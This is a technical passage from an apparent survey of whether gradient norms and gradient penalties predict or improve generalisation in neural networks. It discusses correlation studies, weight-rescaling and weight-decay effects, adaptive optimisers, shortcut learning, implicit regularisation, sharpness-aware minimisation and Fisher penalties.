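Across 25 ImageNet classifiers, the gradient norm had an average correlation of −0.845 with validation accuracy, so models with smaller norms tended to be more accurate. Within a family of five residual networks of different depths, the correlation was −0.965. The results were similar for object detection and segmentation (outlining the objects in an image). For 12 segmentation models, the norm's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.979.

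These correlations are less useful than they look. In the segmentation test, Wu and Summa calculated the gradients on labelled validation images, which can be used to measure accuracy directly. For the ImageNet classifiers, they calculated correlations over the course of training. Accuracy and the gradient norm both change during training, which alone can make them correlate.

Checkpoint selection is a better test of practical value. Wu and Summa chose the checkpoint with the smallest smoothed gradient norm near the end of training. When they used the same configuration for seven architectures, the chosen checkpoints were on average 4.24 percentage points less accurate than the best available ones. Tuning the smoothing for each architecture reduced the gap to 1.12 points, but they describe this result as an optimistic upper bound.

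Wu and Summa report the opposite relationship in a diffusion model, where larger final-layer gradients went with better images. Dupuis and colleagues, also studying diffusion models, found that larger gradients went with larger generalisation gaps. These results could both be right because they concern different gradients and different outcomes. Still, a rule such as "choose the smallest norm" clearly does not carry over from one task to another. Wu and Summa call their experiments illustrative and say that comparisons between different families of architecture remain unreliable.

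### Predicting the outcome from the first few passes

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, August 2026) examines how well the early part of a training run predicts its final result. It covers 23,788 runs with three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Each run used a different combination of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and batch normalisation, and lasted up to 15 passes through the training data.

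They recorded the training loss, the training accuracy, the growth of the weight norm and a gradient signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is similar to the one Liu and colleagues use, but they calculated it across batches instead of single examples, with up to 200,000 weights and 40 batches in each pass. They then trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard prediction model, to predict final test accuracy from these measurements and the four settings.

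After five passes, the predictions explained between 92 and 99 per cent of the variance in final accuracy on held-out runs. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the average error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 26.9 for always guessing the mean. Predictions made after one pass already explained about 94 per cent of the variance for this network.

Naik and colleagues tested what the internal measurements add by comparing predictions from the loss and accuracy curves alone with predictions that also used the gradient ratio and weight growth.

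| Data and network | Increase in the share of variance explained, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 1.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, residual network | 3.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | 0.5 |

Adding the gradient ratio and weight growth together gives a consistent but mostly small improvement, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes. In the first row, they reduced the average error by 2.6 points. Adding the four settings to the curves, without any gradient measurements, reduced it by about 3.5 points, from 7.5 to 4.0.

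The study is only indirectly about generalisation because it predicts final accuracy rather than the generalisation gap. Naik and colleagues also deliberately included many runs close to the boundary between success and failure, so the early measurements probably predict, in large part, whether training works at all. The measurements do not include accuracy on held-out images, so we do not know whether the gradient ratio would add any predictive value to an early validation score.

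The predictors transferred unevenly across datasets and architectures. One trained on residual networks for CIFAR-10 had an average error of 31.3 points on the same architecture for Fashion-MNIST, compared with 3.8 for a predictor trained on Fashion-MNIST, though it still ranked the runs fairly well. On CIFAR-10, transfer from residual to fully connected networks was much weaker than for any other change of architecture. The largest errors came from runs that looked normal for five passes and then stalled or collapsed. Naik and colleagues recommend using the predictions to support a person's decisions, not to stop runs automatically.

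### Fine-tuning and unlabelled data

Gradient norms also appear in methods for predicting the result of fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model trains further on a smaller dataset. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the mean and variance of the batch gradient norm over a short trial run as two of its inputs. It does not treat smaller norms as better, because very large norms can indicate unstable training, while very small ones can mean that the data add little to what the model has already learned. In the second case, the generalisation gap may well be small, but fine-tuning also brings little benefit.

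Predicting accuracy on unlabelled data is harder, because the gradient of the loss depends on the label. We could use the network's own prediction as the label, but then the gradient would be small whenever the network is confident, even if it is wrong, because the factor p − y in the final layer's gradient would be close to zero. The gradient would then carry much the same information as the confidence, which takes less computation. Wu and Summa found that the gradient norm generally matched or outperformed confidence, but they used true labels.

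### What the measurements cost

The obvious alternative to all these measures is a held-out set. Hoeffding's inequality, which Dziugaite and colleagues use to filter out noise, guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on m held-out examples is within √(ln(40)/(2m)) of the true error rate. Replacing 40 with 40k extends the guarantee to k networks tested on the same examples, including the one that scores best.

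| Held-out examples | Margin for one network | Margin for 1,000 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 23.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |

No gradient-based guarantee for an ordinary deep network is nearly as tight as the one in the last row. Using the same 10,000 examples to choose among 1,000 networks widens that row's margin of error by less than one percentage point.

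Testing on a held-out set also takes little computation. Each test example needs one forward pass, while a gradient also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on 50,000 images for 50 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 19,550 steps. Measuring 200 per-example gradient norms at every step would take more computation than the training itself. Measuring them at every hundredth step would take as much as about 118,000 forward passes, or nearly 12 tests on 10,000 held-out images.

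Memory can be a further problem, because training software normally adds up the gradients in a batch without storing each one. For the small Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, storing 128 separate gradients takes about 0.84 gigabytes. For a fully connected layer, we can avoid this. One example's gradient for the layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the derivative δ of the loss with respect to the layer's output before the activation function. Its squared norm is therefore

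‖a‖² × ‖δ‖²

The software computes both vectors anyway. Convolutional and attention layers use the same weights at many positions, so each gradient is a sum of such products and its norm takes more computation to find. Aach and colleagues cite work by Gray and colleagues on approximations that need less computation, including the finding that normalisation layers alone are enough to predict the gradient noise scale in transformers.

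If we need only the average over examples, there is an even cheaper method. Large training runs often split each batch between several processors, and each processor computes the gradient of its own part before they combine the results. This gives squared norms at two batch sizes. Suppose the average is 4.1 for parts of 32 examples and 0.6 for whole batches of 256. Subtracting one from the other removes the average gradient's contribution and leaves only the variance terms, so

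gradient variance ≈ (4.1 − 0.6)/(1/32 − 1/256) = 128

The squared norm of the average gradient is then 4.1 − 128/32 = 0.1, and the mean squared per-example norm is 128.1. This calculation takes almost no compute, but the estimate is noisy and needs averaging over many steps.

The overhead is small enough that the signal is worth recording during any large run, as an early warning or to help explain a change in the generalisation gap. It is harder to justify as a replacement for a held-out set, whose main drawback is that it leaves fewer examples for training. If the test error falls as n^(−0.43), as Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST, then holding out 5,000 of 60,000 examples raises the error by about 4 per cent in relative terms, for instance from 2.00 to 2.08 per cent.

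A measure that needs no held-out labels would be most valuable when labels are very scarce. With 100 labelled examples, holding out 20 leaves a fifth less data for training and still gives a margin of error of 30 percentage points. But the smallest training sets in the two large ranking studies had 6,250 images, so neither study shows whether any measure is reliable with so few examples.

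## When is a small gradient norm misleading?

A network that does badly on new data can still have a small gradient norm. An example's weight gradient is the error in the output times the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, and either factor can shrink in such a network. The error shrinks if the network memorises the example, or if it already classifies the example correctly and its outputs are scaled up. The derivative can shrink because it depends on the scale of the weights.

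### Memorised labels

A network that has memorised random labels and one that has learned from true labels can both end training with almost no error on their training examples, and therefore almost no gradient. The gradient norm at the final weights can't be used to distinguish them, however much their generalisation gaps differ.

The examples influenced the network earlier, while it was still fitting them, and a sum over training includes that period. This is why the accumulated variance was so much larger with random labels in Yang and Chaudhari's runs. The sum is the best available fix, but it can't be computed from the finished network, so it has to be recorded during training. Final gradients are more informative if training stops before they vanish, as it did for the networks that Jiang and colleagues ranked.

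Another fix is to compute the gradients on new examples. Li and colleagues prove a second version of their bound for random batches, which uses the mean squared gradient norm on new examples instead of training examples. Memorising the training set does not make these gradients vanish. If a network is almost certain of the wrong class for a new image, the vector of errors in its predicted probabilities has a length of about 1.4, compared with almost zero for the images it has memorised. But, like the tests of the Takeuchi formula, this fix requires new labelled examples.

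### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. With ReLU activations, we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the output for any input. This divides the first layer's gradient by α and multiplies the second layer's by α.

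The simplest case is the model f = abx, with two weights a and b and the loss ½(f − y)². Suppose the input x is 1 and the output is too high by 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to a is then b, and the derivative with respect to b is a, so the squared gradient norm is a² + b². The weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 both give the function f = x, but the squared gradient norm is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

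If the two layers have gradient norms p and q, rescaling them in this way changes the squared norm to p²/α² + α²q². This can grow without limit but is never below 2pq, which is 2 in the example. A network with a large norm may therefore just have unbalanced layers. Dinh and colleagues similarly prove that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent one where the curvature is as large as we like.

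Changing the units of the weights can make the gradient norm arbitrarily small. If a program stores u = 100w in place of each weight w, every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, and training exactly as before requires a step size 10,000 times larger. This leaves the product of step size and squared gradient norm unchanged, along with the path error of Nikolakakis and colleagues and the Γ of Chen and colleagues. In the Langevin bound, the noise in u must be 100 times larger, so the factors cancel there too.

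These theorems also hold under layer rescaling, because their bounds depend on the weights that training actually visited. Rescaling a finished network changes neither its predictions nor its training history, so the bound from the original run still applies. Rescaling the starting weights, however, changes how the network learns. In the two-weight model, one step of size 0.001 lowers the output by 0.002 from a = b = 1, but by 0.1 from a = 10 and b = 0.1. The larger gradient norm at the second starting point reflects a real difference in how much training on the example changes the function.

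Measures taken only at the final weights need a different remedy, such as multiplying each layer's gradient norm by the norm of its weights. In the example, this product is 1 for both weights at either setting. The Takeuchi formula, trace(H⁻¹C)/n, is also unaffected by any smooth, invertible change of weights at a minimum where H has an inverse, because the changes in H and C cancel. It loses this property when researchers ignore flat directions, since rescaling can change which directions count as flat. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a flatness measure that rescaling does not affect.

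Normalising a gradient norm can also make it more sensitive to how a network's weights are scaled. Wu and Summa suggest dividing their final-layer gradient norm by either the norm of the features or the norm of the final layer's weights. If the features double and the final weights halve, the outputs stay the same but the gradient doubles. Dividing by the feature norm cancels this change exactly, while dividing by the weight norm increases it to a factor of four. Wu and Summa nevertheless found dividing by the weight norm more stable within older families of convolutional networks. A measure that depends on scale can therefore still be useful for comparing similar networks, and removing that dependence does not guarantee that a measure predicts anything.

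### Normalisation layers and weight decay

Most large networks contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by α doesn't change the output, because the layer undoes the scaling. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that this scaling divides their gradient by α. Doubling these weights therefore quarters their squared gradient norm without changing any prediction.

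Ordinary SGD lengthens these weights by itself. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to them, and by Pythagoras' theorem each step adds η²‖g‖² to their squared length, where η is the step size and g is the gradient. Suppose the weights start with length 1, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient norm is always 1 divided by the length of the weights. After 10,000 steps, the weights are 3.8 times as long and the squared gradient norm has fallen to a fourteenth of its original value, even if the network has learned nothing.

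The squared gradient norm summed over training is less misleading. When the weight vector is twice as long, each step rotates it only a quarter as far, so the same progress takes four times as many steps. Each step adds a quarter as much to the sum, so the total stays about the same.

Weight decay works against this growth by shrinking the weights a little at every step. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, uses the balance between the two to explain why gradient norms often rise late in long training runs. With weight decay of strength λ, each step removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared length of the weights, and the gradient adds η²‖g‖². The length stops changing when these are equal, which gives

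‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

Defazio checked this on ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with a constant step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The formula predicts a ratio of 0.045. The layers started with different ratios, but these soon converged on the predicted value and stayed there.

Most training schedules lower the step size η towards zero, which raises the balanced ratio of gradient norm to weight norm. If η falls by a factor of 100, the balanced ratio rises tenfold. The gradient norm is inversely proportional to the weight norm, so the weights shrink by a factor of about 3.2 and the gradient grows by the same factor. In practice the ratio lags behind its balanced value, because smaller steps also slow the adjustment. When Defazio trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. Runs of 10 billion tokens were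 too short to show the rise.

Defazio corrects this by multiplying the weight decay by η/η_max, where η_max is the highest step size in the schedule. The balanced ratio then stays at √(2λ/η_max) throughout training. This removed most of the rise in gradient norm in the language model. In ResNet-50 it removed the sharp rise at the end, but the norm still rose slowly throughout training, which the theory does not explain.

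The formula strictly applies only to a layer directly followed by normalisation, and most layers in the language model were not. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, doubts that the right angle between gradient and weights is the real cause. Chou trained a vision transformer on ImageNet while cancelling the length added to the weights by the part of each step perpendicular to them. The gradient norm and accuracy hardly changed (77.15 per cent accuracy against 77.45). Chou derives the same correction by assuming instead that updates late in training are unrelated to the current weights, and finds that it stabilises the weight and gradient norms.

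A change in the length of the weights can change the gradient norm even when the step size doesn't fall. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) studied a training method that keeps the step size high and averages the weights over time. Averaging roughly halved the length of the weights, and with ordinary weight decay the gradient norm more than doubled during training. It changed by only 25 per cent with a conventional schedule, and was nearly constant with a corrected form of weight decay.

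A late rise or steady fall in the gradient norm during training is therefore weak evidence that individual examples are gaining or losing influence. Defazio notes that earlier observations of gradients shrinking towards zero came largely from small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, which networks can fit almost perfectly. On larger and noisier datasets, noise and the scale of the normalised layers dominate the norm. Differences in the norm between runs are also weak evidence of differences in influence. In van Laarhoven's model of SGD, for example, raising the weight decay sixteenfold at a fixed step size halves the length of the weights and so doubles the gradient norm.

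It helps to plot each layer's gradient norm multiplied by its weight norm, with the step size on the same chart. In the example where the weight norm grew by a factor of 3.8, this product stays at 1 throughout, as it should, because nothing has changed.

### Larger outputs, smaller gradients

Scaling the outputs changes the other factor in the gradient, the error. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its outputs by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any predictions. The table shows the effect for two classes, giving the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the right class's output. The margin is the right class's output minus the other class's output.

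| Outputs multiplied by | Correct example, margin 2 | The same, in standard 32-bit arithmetic | Wrong example, margin −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0 | 1.000 |

If the scaling happens in the final layer's weights, that layer's gradient shrinks by the same factor as these entries. The zero in the table is a rounding error. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain that standard software computes the probability of the right class and then subtracts 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result rounds to zero once the margin exceeds about 16.6.

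Scaling up the outputs leaves the gap in error rate unchanged but widens the gap in cross-entropy, and the training gradients can vanish at the same time. For example, a new example misclassified with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.1. Multiplying the outputs by ten raises its loss to 20, while the loss on the training examples is close to zero. In Yang and Chaudhari's equation, the widening gap appears as a negative contraction factor, because almost no gradient variance is left to explain it.

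Training itself tends to scale up a network's outputs. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, using 40 per cent of all pairs. Once a network had fitted these pairs, its updates pointed increasingly in the direction that enlarges the outputs. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.9. Without weight decay, the gradients for the right answers eventually rounded to zero and learning stopped, with test accuracy still at chance. When Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that lies along the current weights, the networks generalised quickly. The training data therefore contained enough information to solve the task, but the vanishing gradients did not indicate that the earlier networks had failed to use it.

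On some tasks, networks often reach high test accuracy only long after they have fitted the training set, a delay known as grokking. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, studied how output scale affects this delay in small networks. On the task of computing remainders after division by 59, raising the weight norm by 15 per cent lengthened the time to 90 per cent test accuracy from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Truong then kept the higher weight norm but divided the outputs by a constant before computing the loss. Dividing by enough to match the original output scale removed 83 per cent of the extra delay, and dividing by 1.7 removed all of it. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. In these runs, larger outputs, which shrink the gradients on fitted examples, went with later generalisation. Output scale did not affect the delay in this way with squared error,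 where the targets fix how large the outputs should be.

A simple fix is to scale all networks' outputs to a common size before computing their gradients. Comparing networks at the same training loss has much the same effect. Neither method would detect memorisation, because a network that has memorised its labels can have the same output scale and training loss as one that has not.

### Adaptive optimisers

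With plain SGD, a smaller gradient at least means a smaller step. Adam breaks this link. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient for a weight has a steady size g, the size of the step is

η × g/(g + ε)

At g = 1 the step is almost exactly η, and at g = 0.0001 it is 0.9999η. Shrinking every gradient by a factor of 10,000 therefore lowers the squared norm by a factor of 100 million but barely changes how far the weights move. The step halves only when g falls to 10⁻⁸. Barron and colleagues calculate that as a classifier scales up its outputs, the steps stay near full size until the margin reaches about 18, the logarithm of 1/ε.

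We can measure an example's influence under Adam by dividing its gradient for each weight by Adam's divisor for that weight, using values the optimiser already stores. This measure misses part of the influence, because the example also helped determine those divisors at earlier steps.

The same dependence on the past makes it harder to extend the Langevin proof to Adam. In that proof, only one example's contribution to the next step differs between the two runs. Under Adam, the two runs would also have different divisors, which change the contributions of all the other examples. Li and colleagues extend their theorem to Polyak's and Nesterov's momentum, but not to Adam.

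Muon, an optimiser that has become common for large models since 2025, removes even more information about the size of the gradient. It replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all 1, so the size of the step does not depend on the size of the gradient. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) points out that Defazio's reason for correcting weight decay, the late rise in gradient norms, therefore does not apply to Muon. Apte still recommends the correction for Muon, because constant weight decay can stop training from reaching a minimum of the loss.

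Very small gradients can come just before a collapse in test accuracy. Barron and colleagues trained a small network with Adam to compute the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. At around step 1,250, the margins passed 16.6 and the gradients for the right answers rounded to zero. With almost no gradient, Adam's divisors shrank. When a few gradients reappeared, dividing them by such small numbers produced a huge step, which cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 per cent. After Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss calculation to avoid the rounding error, the network trained smoothly and reached 85 per cent.

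### Shortcuts that fail elsewhere

A small gradient norm can be misleading when new data come from a different distribution than the training data, even if the norm is computed accurately and scaled correctly. All the guarantees assume that the two distributions are the same. When they differ, the expected loss on new data is the training loss, plus the generalisation gap on the training distribution, plus the change in expected loss between the two distributions. Small gradients and large datasets can limit the generalisation gap, but they don't affect the change in expected loss between distributions.

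Suppose a linear model classifies photographs of two kinds of animal, labelled +1 and −1. One input describes the animal's shape and equals the label. The other describes the background and equals three times the label in every training photograph, because each animal was photographed in its usual habitat. Gradient flow on the squared loss, starting from zero weights, gives a weight of 0.1 on shape and 0.3 on background. The table compares this model with one whose only input is the shape.

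| Quantity | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated squared gradient norm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient variance during training | 0 | 0 |
| Generalisation gap | 0 | 0 |
| Output for label +1, usual background | 1 | 1 |
| Output for label +1, opposite background | 1 | −0.8 |

No gradient measure in the table distinguishes the two models, but the second has learned to rely on the background as a shortcut and gets every animal wrong when the backgrounds are swapped. A larger dataset from the same source would not help, because each new photograph would repeat the same pattern. Stability does not distinguish the models either, since leaving out one training example would change neither of them.

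The gradients can help reveal the shortcut if some training examples break the pattern. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows an animal against the opposite background, and the model has reached the same weights as before. The squared gradient norm is zero on the other 99 photographs and 32.4 on the exception. The mean is 0.32, down from 10 at the start of training, so someone who looked only at the mean would think the model had learned the task well. Listing the examples with the largest gradients would bring up the exception, but someone would have to inspect them, because wrongly labelled photographs can also have large gradients. If no training example breaks the pattern, the gradients can't reveal the shortcut, and finding it requires labelled examples from the new setting or prior knowledge of how the photographs were taken.

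## Does making gradients smaller improve test performance?

Adding a penalty for large gradients to the training loss often lowers an image classifier's error rate on new data, usually by a few percentage points or less. A penalty that is too strong, or that starts too early in training with Adam, can raise the error rate.

These experiments change the gradients on purpose, so they are better evidence of causation than rankings of trained networks. But a penalty also changes the speed, path and end point of training, and any of these could explain a gain in test performance.

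### The penalty hidden in gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent already contains a mild penalty of this kind. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that full-batch training with step size η stays close to gradient flow on a slightly different loss:

modified loss = training loss + (η/4)‖ḡ‖²

To see where the extra term comes from, compare one step with gradient flow that runs for a time η from the same weights w. The step ends at w − ηḡ. Along the flow, the gradient changes as the weights move, so to second order in η the flow ends at

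w − ηḡ + (η²/2)Hḡ

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. The two end points differ by (η²/2)Hḡ. Now run the flow on the modified loss instead. The gradient of ‖ḡ‖² is 2Hḡ, so the penalty adds −(η/2)Hḡ to the velocity. Over a time η this moves the weights by −(η²/2)Hḡ, which cancels the difference. The remaining error per step is of order η³ instead of η².

The table shows one step for a single weight that starts at 1, with a constant curvature and a minimum at 0.

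| Step size × curvature | Gradient descent | Flow on the training loss | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

The modified loss describes gradient descent well in the first row but is useless in the last, where gradient descent jumps between 1 and −1 forever. Full-batch training of real networks tends to raise the curvature until its product with the learning rate is about 2, so the modified loss is most reliable before that point.

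The penalty is zero wherever the average gradient is zero, so every minimum of the training loss is still a minimum of the modified loss. The penalty can only influence which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with the two-weight model f = abx. Suppose the input and target are both 1, and training starts at a = 3 and b = 1. Any weights with ab = 1 fit perfectly. Training ends where a² + b² is 8.2 with very small steps, 7.9 with steps of 0.1, and 6.4 with steps of 0.2. In this model a² + b² is the curvature at the minimum, so larger steps lead to a flatter minimum.

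All three minima give the same function, f = x, so the flatter one predicts no better. In a deep network, different minima usually give different functions, and only experiments can show whether the penalty favours functions that predict better.

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks of various widths on MNIST with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Networks that were wider or trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. The comparison across widths is hard to interpret because their gradient measure is the squared norm divided by the number of weights, which can fall just because the network is larger. As a control, they added the gradient penalty explicitly when training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They reported that test accuracy rose by more than 12 per cent, and call this an initial demonstration.

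### The penalty with random batches

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* extends the result to SGD that uses each example once per pass. Averaged over the order of the batches, the weights after one pass lie close to gradient flow on

training loss + (η/4) × mean squared norm of the batch gradients

SGD computes each batch's gradient after earlier batches have changed the weights. Averaged over all batch orders, each batch interacts equally with every other batch but never with itself, and these missing self-interactions produce the penalty.

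For random batches of B examples out of n, the expected penalty is

(η/4) × [ ‖ḡ‖² + (n − B)/(n − 1) × gradient variance/B ]

With one example per batch, this is η/4 times the mean squared per-example gradient norm, which Li and colleagues sum over training in their Langevin bound. With batches of 100 and a noise scale of 10,000, the variance part is about 100 times as large as the part from the average gradient. Small batches therefore penalise differences between the gradients of individual examples. The variance part can also be positive at a minimum of the training loss, so it can favour some minima over others.

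The paper tests the formula on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with batches of 32 and 6,400 passes through the training data. Without an explicit penalty, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 1/64. The researchers then trained at a learning rate of 1/512, where the hidden penalty is weak, and added the same penalty explicitly. This raised test accuracy, and the best penalty coefficient was also 1/64, as the formula implies. The best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy without the explicit penalty, but the two were equal with it.

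Another experiment weakened the hidden penalty by taking several smaller steps on each batch before moving to the next. With 16 steps per batch, the best test accuracy of a larger network fell from 93.5 to 88.8 per cent, although it received 16 times as many updates.

These results are better than we would expect from the derivation, which assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, this product is about 24. The paper calls the assumption an extreme approximation and notes that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates.

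*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to the adaptive optimisers Adam and RMSProp. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate hidden penalties from training itself. They measure how far the weight updates deviate from the loss gradient, then fit the strength of a proposed penalty to the deviations. The method recovered penalties they had added deliberately, as well as the known effect of stopping training early. It could help in networks where nobody can derive the penalty by hand.

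### Explicit penalties and sharpness-aware minimisation

The only way to strengthen the hidden penalty in full-batch training is to raise the learning rate, and training eventually becomes unstable. An explicit penalty can be stronger. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimise

training loss + λ‖ḡ‖

The gradient of the second term is λHu, where u = ḡ/‖ḡ‖ is the direction of the gradient. The Hessian is too large to compute for a deep network, but we only need its product with u, and two gradients a short distance r apart give a good approximation:

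Hu ≈ [ gradient at (w + ru) − gradient at w ] / r

Writing α for λ/r, each update then follows

(1 − α) × gradient at w + α × gradient at (w + ru)

With α = 1, this is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that Foret and colleagues introduced shortly before. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) describes SAM as the most popular way of finding flat minima. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights. For a small shift Δ, the loss at w + Δ is approximately the loss at w plus Δ·ḡ. This is largest when Δ points along the gradient and has length r, so

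highest loss nearby ≈ training loss + r‖ḡ‖

To first order, SAM is therefore a gradient penalty of strength r. The two differ near a minimum, where the gradient almost vanishes and the next term in the expansion dominates. This term can be as large as r²/2 times the largest curvature, or 0.125 for a radius of 0.05 and a curvature of 100. SAM's objective thus penalises sharp minima more than flat ones, even where the gradient is zero.

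The table gives some of Zhao and colleagues' test error rates in per cent. "Tuned penalty" means they searched for the best α between 0.1 and 0.9. Cutout augments the data by masking a random square in each training image.

| Network and data | Standard training | SAM | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99 | 16.53 | 16.02 |
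| ViT-S16 (vision transformer), CIFAR-10 | 14.55 | 13.91 | 13.66 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |
| VGG16 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 with cutout | 5.31 | 6.17 | 5.19 |
| VGG16 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 with cutout | 26.98 | 27.13 | 27.07 |

Penalising the gradient norm improved test performance in most settings, but each penalised step needs two gradients, so standard training used about half the compute for the same number of passes over the data. The tuned penalty also had one more hyperparameter to adjust than SAM, which may explain part of its lead.

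A penalty can interfere with optimisation. When Zhao and colleagues used SAM to train VGG16 on CIFAR-10, training failed at the learning rate that worked best for standard training, so they had to lower it. The higher error rate under SAM may therefore come from the lower learning rate.

More recent work mostly refines these methods or questions why they help. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) penalises the gradients of only a few selected layers, to avoid doubling the computation needed for training. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) finds that SAM modestly improves test accuracy, but concludes that the benefit of flatness is fundamentally different from the benefit of more data, which would mean that training with SAM can't replace a larger dataset.

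### Which gradients does a penalty shrink?

Success with a penalty on the full-batch gradient would be weak support for the theorems, which mostly contain per-example norms or the gradient variance.

In practice, gradient penalties use batch gradients. When the noise scale is high, most of a batch gradient's squared norm comes from variance among the examples' gradients, so shrinking the norm mainly means making those gradients smaller or more alike.

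The tests in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* support this reading. Different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy as long as the ratio of the penalty coefficient to the batch size stayed the same. We would expect this if the variance part causes most of the improvement, because that part is proportional to the same ratio. If the average gradient were responsible, the batch size would not matter.

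### Suppressing early growth in the Fisher trace

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) penalised the trace of the Fisher matrix in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. This trace is a measure of curvature, and it equals the mean squared norm of the per-example gradients when labels are drawn from the network's own predictions.

They found that a small learning rate can make this trace rise sharply early in training. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this happened with a learning rate of 0.001 but not with 0.0316, and the network trained at 0.001 overfitted badly. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, runs with a larger trace after two to seven passes through the training data ended with lower test accuracy. The runs differed in learning rate or batch size, either of which could affect both the trace and the accuracy. Jiang and colleagues, who varied seven settings, found early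 gradient variance almost useless as a predictor.

Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore suppressed the trace directly. Their Fisher penalty is the squared norm of a batch's average gradient, with labels drawn from the network's predictions. This penalty still targets per-example gradient norms. For any image, the gradient averages to zero over labels drawn this way, so the dot products between different images' gradients also average to zero. That makes the expected penalty equal to the Fisher trace divided by the batch size.

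The table gives test accuracies in per cent. In every column except the first, the learning rate was 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one.

| Network and data | Best learning rate, no penalty | No penalty | Input-gradient penalty | Batch-gradient penalty, true labels | Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67 | 52.57 | 52.79 | 56.44 | 56.73 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86 | 36.86 | 45.26 | 47.35 | 49.87 |
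| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94 | 71.32 | 75.68 | 75.73 | 79.66 |

The Fisher penalty more than made up for the poor learning rate in all three cases. It also reduced the generalisation gap. Without a penalty, the networks with the small learning rate reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy, so the gap in error rate for VGG11 was about 63 points. With the penalty, its test error was 50 per cent, so the gap was at most 50 points.

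With the best learning rate and standard data augmentation, the penalty still improved accuracy in four of five settings. The gains were largest for the Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet (54.7 to 60.0 per cent) and VGG11 on CIFAR-100 (59.8 to 65.1). The accuracy of DenseNet, another convolutional network, fell slightly (74.4 to 74.2).

Jastrzębski and colleagues found that final accuracy was significantly lower when they postponed the penalty, although a short delay seemed to help. In another experiment, they trained one network with strong regularisation and one with weak regularisation for 20 passes, then trained eight copies of each in the same way, with weak regularisation. The copies with the smaller early trace were more likely to end in flatter minima.

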